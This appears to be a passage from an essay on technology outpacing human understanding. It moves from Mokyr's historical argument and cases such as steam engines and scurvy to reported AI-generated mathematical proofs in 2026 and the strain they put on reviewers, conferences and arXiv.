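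Researchers could have tried to get results even sooner by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, and tens of thousands of people offered to take part. No government approved infecting volunteers with the virus until February 2021, when vaccines were already in use. Officials could have learned more about the danger from better analysis, but they would still have had to decide how much risk a healthy volunteer may take.

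## Whether technology can advance beyond what people understand

Thomas Newcomen's steam engine began pumping water out of an English coal mine in 1712. Newcomen knew that the weight of the air could push a piston into a vacuum, but for more than a century engineers improved steam engines without knowing what limited their efficiency. Sadi Carnot published the first good theory of how heat produces motion in 1824, and physicists worked out the laws of thermodynamics only around 1850. AI could make such gaps common by producing techniques and results faster than people can learn why they work.

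### Mokyr on the knowledge behind techniques

The economic historian Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, argues that techniques nobody understands tend to stop improving. In the 2002 book *The Gifts of Athena*, Mokyr distinguishes knowing how to do something from knowing the facts about nature that explain why it works, which he calls the technique's epistemic base. At its narrowest, the base is only the observation that the technique works. People can still use such a technique, but they have trouble improving it, adapting it to new conditions or finding out why it fails. On Mokyr's account, inventions before about 1800 usually led to a burst of improvements that then died out, while later ones kept improving because the knowledge behind them kept growing.

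Understanding helps partly because it reduces the number of things to try. A design with ten choices and three options for each has 59,049 possible versions. An inventor who knows that six of the choices make no difference has to test only 81.

People could use vaccination before they understood it, but they couldn't extend it to other diseases until they knew more. Edward Jenner showed in 1796 that infection with cowpox, a mild disease, protects people against smallpox. Because nobody knew why this worked, they didn't know how to protect people against diseases that had no mild relative. Louis Pasteur's laboratory developed the next vaccines more than eighty years later, after the germ theory of disease had given researchers the idea of weakening the microbe itself.

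A technique can get worse if people do not know why it works. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice against scurvy in 1795. In the 1860s it switched to West Indian limes, which contain much less vitamin C, and hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had shortened most voyages. Scurvy then broke out on a British Arctic expedition in 1875, and some doctors concluded that citrus juice had never been the cure.

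The history of steam power also offers a case against Mokyr. Coal was expensive in Cornwall, and from 1811 engineers there published monthly figures on how much water each mine's engine raised per bushel of coal. They copied the designs that performed best, and the average engine's performance roughly tripled by the 1840s with little help from theory. It then stopped rising, as Mokyr would expect, though by then fewer mines were reporting figures.

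Breeders and AI developers have gone further with limited understanding. Geneticists still disagree about why crossing inbred lines of corn produces vigorous plants, but breeders understand inheritance well enough to plan a cross and have kept raising yields since the 1930s. AI developers cannot explain how a large model arrives at most of its answers, but they have made models much better every year.

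In all three cases, people could easily test many variations. A Cornish engineer got new figures every month, breeders can plant thousands of plots at once, and a developer can test a model in hours. Jenner's successors could not experiment so freely, because a failed experiment might kill somebody. Missing knowledge therefore probably slows progress most where trials are slow or dangerous.

Mokyr's argument is also hard to test. Historians usually judge how much knowledge a technique needed after seeing where it stalled. And knowledge often grows out of the technique, as Mokyr accepts. Carnot studied heat because steam engines already existed and he wanted to know how efficient they could get.

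### An autumn of proofs

Mathematics and theoretical computer science are the first fields in which AI has clearly produced important results faster than experts can absorb them. One of those results concerns the multiplication of matrices, or tables of numbers. The textbook method takes about n³ multiplications for two matrices with n rows and n columns. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that any method can approach. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 3 gives a trillion operations. The best exponent known in 2024, about 2.371, gives about three billion. Many researchers expected the true value to be 2, which would give 100 million.

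The true value is 9/4, or a billion operations in this example. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) recounts that OpenAI released an AI-written proof in early October that methods can reach 9/4, at least for tables of complex numbers. Rafael Pass soon gave an independent proof, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended the result to every number system of the relevant kind. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4* (Shpilka, 2026) explained the method for other researchers and added an explicit algorithm.

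On November 24 OpenAI released a 111-page paper proving that no method can achieve an exponent below 9/4. If a faster method existed, it could be used repeatedly to shrink a network that tests whether all the items in a list are different, until the network was smaller than a separate proof allows. OpenAI also wrote the result in Lean, a program that checks every logical step of a proof. The Lean version covers the value of the exponent but leaves out methods that use division, which the written theorem includes. In *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026), Go Check Yourself reports that it rebuilt the Lean proof from its 592 parts and ran it through two different checkers, and that the proof passed both.

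The paper contained a second major result that OpenAI had not pointed out. Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT found it when they read the proof, according to *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026). On the way to 9/4, the model had shown that a circuit for testing whether all the items in a list are different must grow faster than the list. Researchers had been trying to prove something like this since the early 1970s, partly because of its connection to P versus NP, the most famous open problem in computer science. Zamir called the paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" and said researchers did not yet understand how the model had reached the result.

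People did more of the explaining in another case. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and the textbook method takes about n² steps. The textbook method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of n points in a network takes about n³. Researchers had failed for decades to lower either exponent and had come to assume that nobody could. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) lowered them to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Anthropic's model Claude found the algorithm, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it and worked out further consequences.

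Claude's algorithm adapts a method that Don Coppersmith published in 1982. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other formulas and failed. Earlier researchers had also proved many results of the form "a fast method for problem B would give a fast method for problem A". They had mostly used these results to argue that B must be hard, because A seemed to be. Because researchers had spent years working out how the problems were related, Claude's fast method for one such B also gave faster methods for 3SUM, shortest routes and many other problems.

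In late October, OpenAI and Anthropic both refuted the exponential time hypothesis, a 1999 conjecture about how long it must take to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic problem. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days, according to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). A month later, Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another simplification. Hexagon, a website for mathematics papers, labels each one by how well people understand it. It labels Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) "Human understanding: some parts".

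In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) describes a dinner with colleagues on November 24. They were still trying to take in AI proofs of an algebraic version of P versus NP when, before dessert, they learned of the 9/4 paper. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, already felt to him like "last week's news".

### What a proof is for

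Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal objected to this race before most of these results appeared. Tao (2026) published their declaration, signed on September 11, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can solve major problems, but they call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, which is understanding.

The medalists argue that when somebody solved a famous problem in the past, other mathematicians studied the solution, gave talks about it and simplified it until a student could learn it from a textbook. Some of the ideas later became tools for everybody. When companies rush to announce solutions, the medalists write, nobody has time to isolate the new methods or credit earlier work. They fear that AI's ideas will lead nowhere unless mathematicians are willing to develop them. They also worry about students, who learn by working on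 problems that AI can now solve for them.

In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but does not accept that understanding is everyone's main goal. Some mathematicians mostly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do so. Gowers counts himself among them, and the letter seems to call their attitude wrong.

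Proofs and Prompts published two other critics in *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they do not fully understand. The classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages that no one person can absorb. M. Levent Doğan agrees with the medalists about understanding but thinks they blame universities too little, since departments have for decades hired and promoted people for the number of papers they write.

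Sanderson (2026), in *If math is more than proof*, proposes giving mathematicians academic credit for "motivated explanations", which make clear why an idea is a natural one to try, much as they have received credit for new proofs. This would answer part of Doğan's complaint and might persuade more people to do what Shpilka and O'Donnell did, but it would not make them read faster.

### Too many papers

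The shortage of readers is already visible at STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science. Its public list for 2027 has 1,665 papers, compared with about 800 received in each of the two previous years. If every paper needs three reviews, each of the 99 program committee members has to provide or arrange about 50. With 800 papers, each would have about 24.

STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* attributes the pressure to AI tools, which now let people write papers on important problems without understanding them. Such authors probably couldn't answer basic questions about their work at the conference. STOC therefore limits each author to five papers and publishes all submissions under their authors' names. Each paper also needs a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one author explains it. Authors may use AI to prepare the talk, but a person has to give it. STOC's *Author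 Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk, whatever its technical merits.

The videos test whether a person understands the result, not whether it is true, so a correct proof could be rejected because it had no competent presenter. That is reasonable for a conference, where people go to learn from each other, but it would make less sense as a way to decide which results to use.

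The preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before publication, has a similar problem. Monthly submissions took eight years to double, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024. They then nearly doubled again in two years, to 40,363, and produced almost 9,000 requests for help from staff and moderators. On October 1, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two papers a month as a stopgap while it improves its procedures (Boboris, 2026, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*). The limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to get around it by taking turns submitting.

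The cap protects moderators' time, but it cannot slow the production of results. OpenAI posted its matrix papers on its own public site, where Pass, Shpilka and the others found them without difficulty. Avasthi (2026) overstates what the cap can do when he objects that the amount of science on record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have, instead of on how much science people are doing.

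### Checking, using and building on a result

Checking that a new result is right, using it, and building on it require very different degrees of understanding.

Checking a formal proof requires little human understanding, because Lean does nearly all of it. But Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means the same as the announced result. For the matrix exponent, a person can check this by reading one short file of definitions. For Anthropic's proof about 3-SAT, AI models compared the Lean version with the printed one, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026). AI may well do such comparisons reliably, but anyone who wants assurance that does not depend on an AI's judgment still has to read the formal statement. Proofs not checked in Lean are riskier, and OpenAI had to withdraw three of them in October after a sign error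 was found.

Using a result requires even less understanding. Most programmers who call a routine for multiplying matrices don't know how it works. But the new results have little practical use. For a list of a billion numbers, lowering the exponent of 3SUM from 2 to 1.9992 saves less than 2 percent of the steps, and the extra complexity of the new method would almost certainly add more steps than that. Maier does not expect the 9/4 result to change practical computing either. For now, these discoveries are useful almost entirely as a basis for further research.

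People still do much of that work. Faisal reports that Zamir thinks people still have to decide which ideas matter, at least for now. The overlooked result about lists is a good example. The agents that wrote papers on open-ended AI research also showed poor judgment about what was worth pursuing.

However, OpenAI's model had been working on the matrix exponent, and there is no sign that anyone asked it to look for other important facts in its proof. A second model asked to do so might have found the result about lists in minutes. AI systems can also already build on each other's work, since the 9/4 paper relies on companion papers that OpenAI's system produced for release on the same day. Mathematics could therefore probably keep advancing for some time in directions that no person follows.

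Whether people could catch up later, despite the burden of knowledge, depends partly on how much they can simplify the proofs. The proof about 3-SAT became much easier to read within a month. The 9/4 paper may take longer to simplify because it is newer and depends on other new manuscripts.

### Designs that nobody can prove

Engineers have no equivalent of Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. A computer can prove that a bridge design meets a formal specification, but the specification rests on assumptions about the river, the traffic and the steel. Whether the design is good depends on how accurate those assumptions are and on whether people want the bridge.

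Engineers can use a design they do not understand when tests are quick and cover everything that matters. In 2006 three small NASA satellites flew with an antenna that looked like a bent paper clip. A program had produced the shape by making random changes to earlier shapes and keeping those that did best in simulation. Nobody could have explained each bend, but engineers could measure the antenna's signal in every direction before launch.

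Tests are less reassuring when they leave out something important. In 1996 Adrian Thompson, a researcher at the University of Sussex, used a similar program to arrange a circuit on a chip so that it could tell two tones apart. The circuit worked very well, but it stopped working properly when Thompson disabled parts that had no connection to the rest. It also did worse on other chips and at other temperatures. The program had apparently exploited quirks of that one chip, much as the navy's cure had depended on one fruit.

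Engineers can also misread a test when no computer is involved. In the early 1950s the manufacturer of the Comet, the first jet airliner, put a test cabin under unusually high pressure to prove its strength, then ran it through many thousands of simulated flights. The high pressure had made the metal around the windows more resistant to fatigue, but nobody at the time understood fatigue well enough to see that the test cabin was no longer like the others. In 1954 two Comets broke up in the air, after about 1,290 and 900 flights.

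A sufficiently capable AI might have understood it, and might also design aircraft on principles that no person has learned. Such aircraft could be safer than today's, but passengers and regulators would have no proof to run through a checker. They would have to rely on tests and on the AI's record with earlier designs. A record takes years to build, and it is weaker evidence about a new design the more that design differs from the earlier ones.

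Building on a design raises the same difficulty. An AI can improve an antenna by testing thousands of versions in a day, but it cannot build a thousand dams to see which ones fail. To improve a dam, a person or an AI has to understand why the last one held.

Society already accepts some techniques that nobody fully understands. Doctors have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades, although researchers still disagree about how it works. An effective dose is close to a harmful one, so doctors test patients' blood regularly throughout treatment. Regulators could similarly allow AI designs that nobody can explain, provided they were closely monitored, but a problem that takes ten years to appear would still go undetected for that long.
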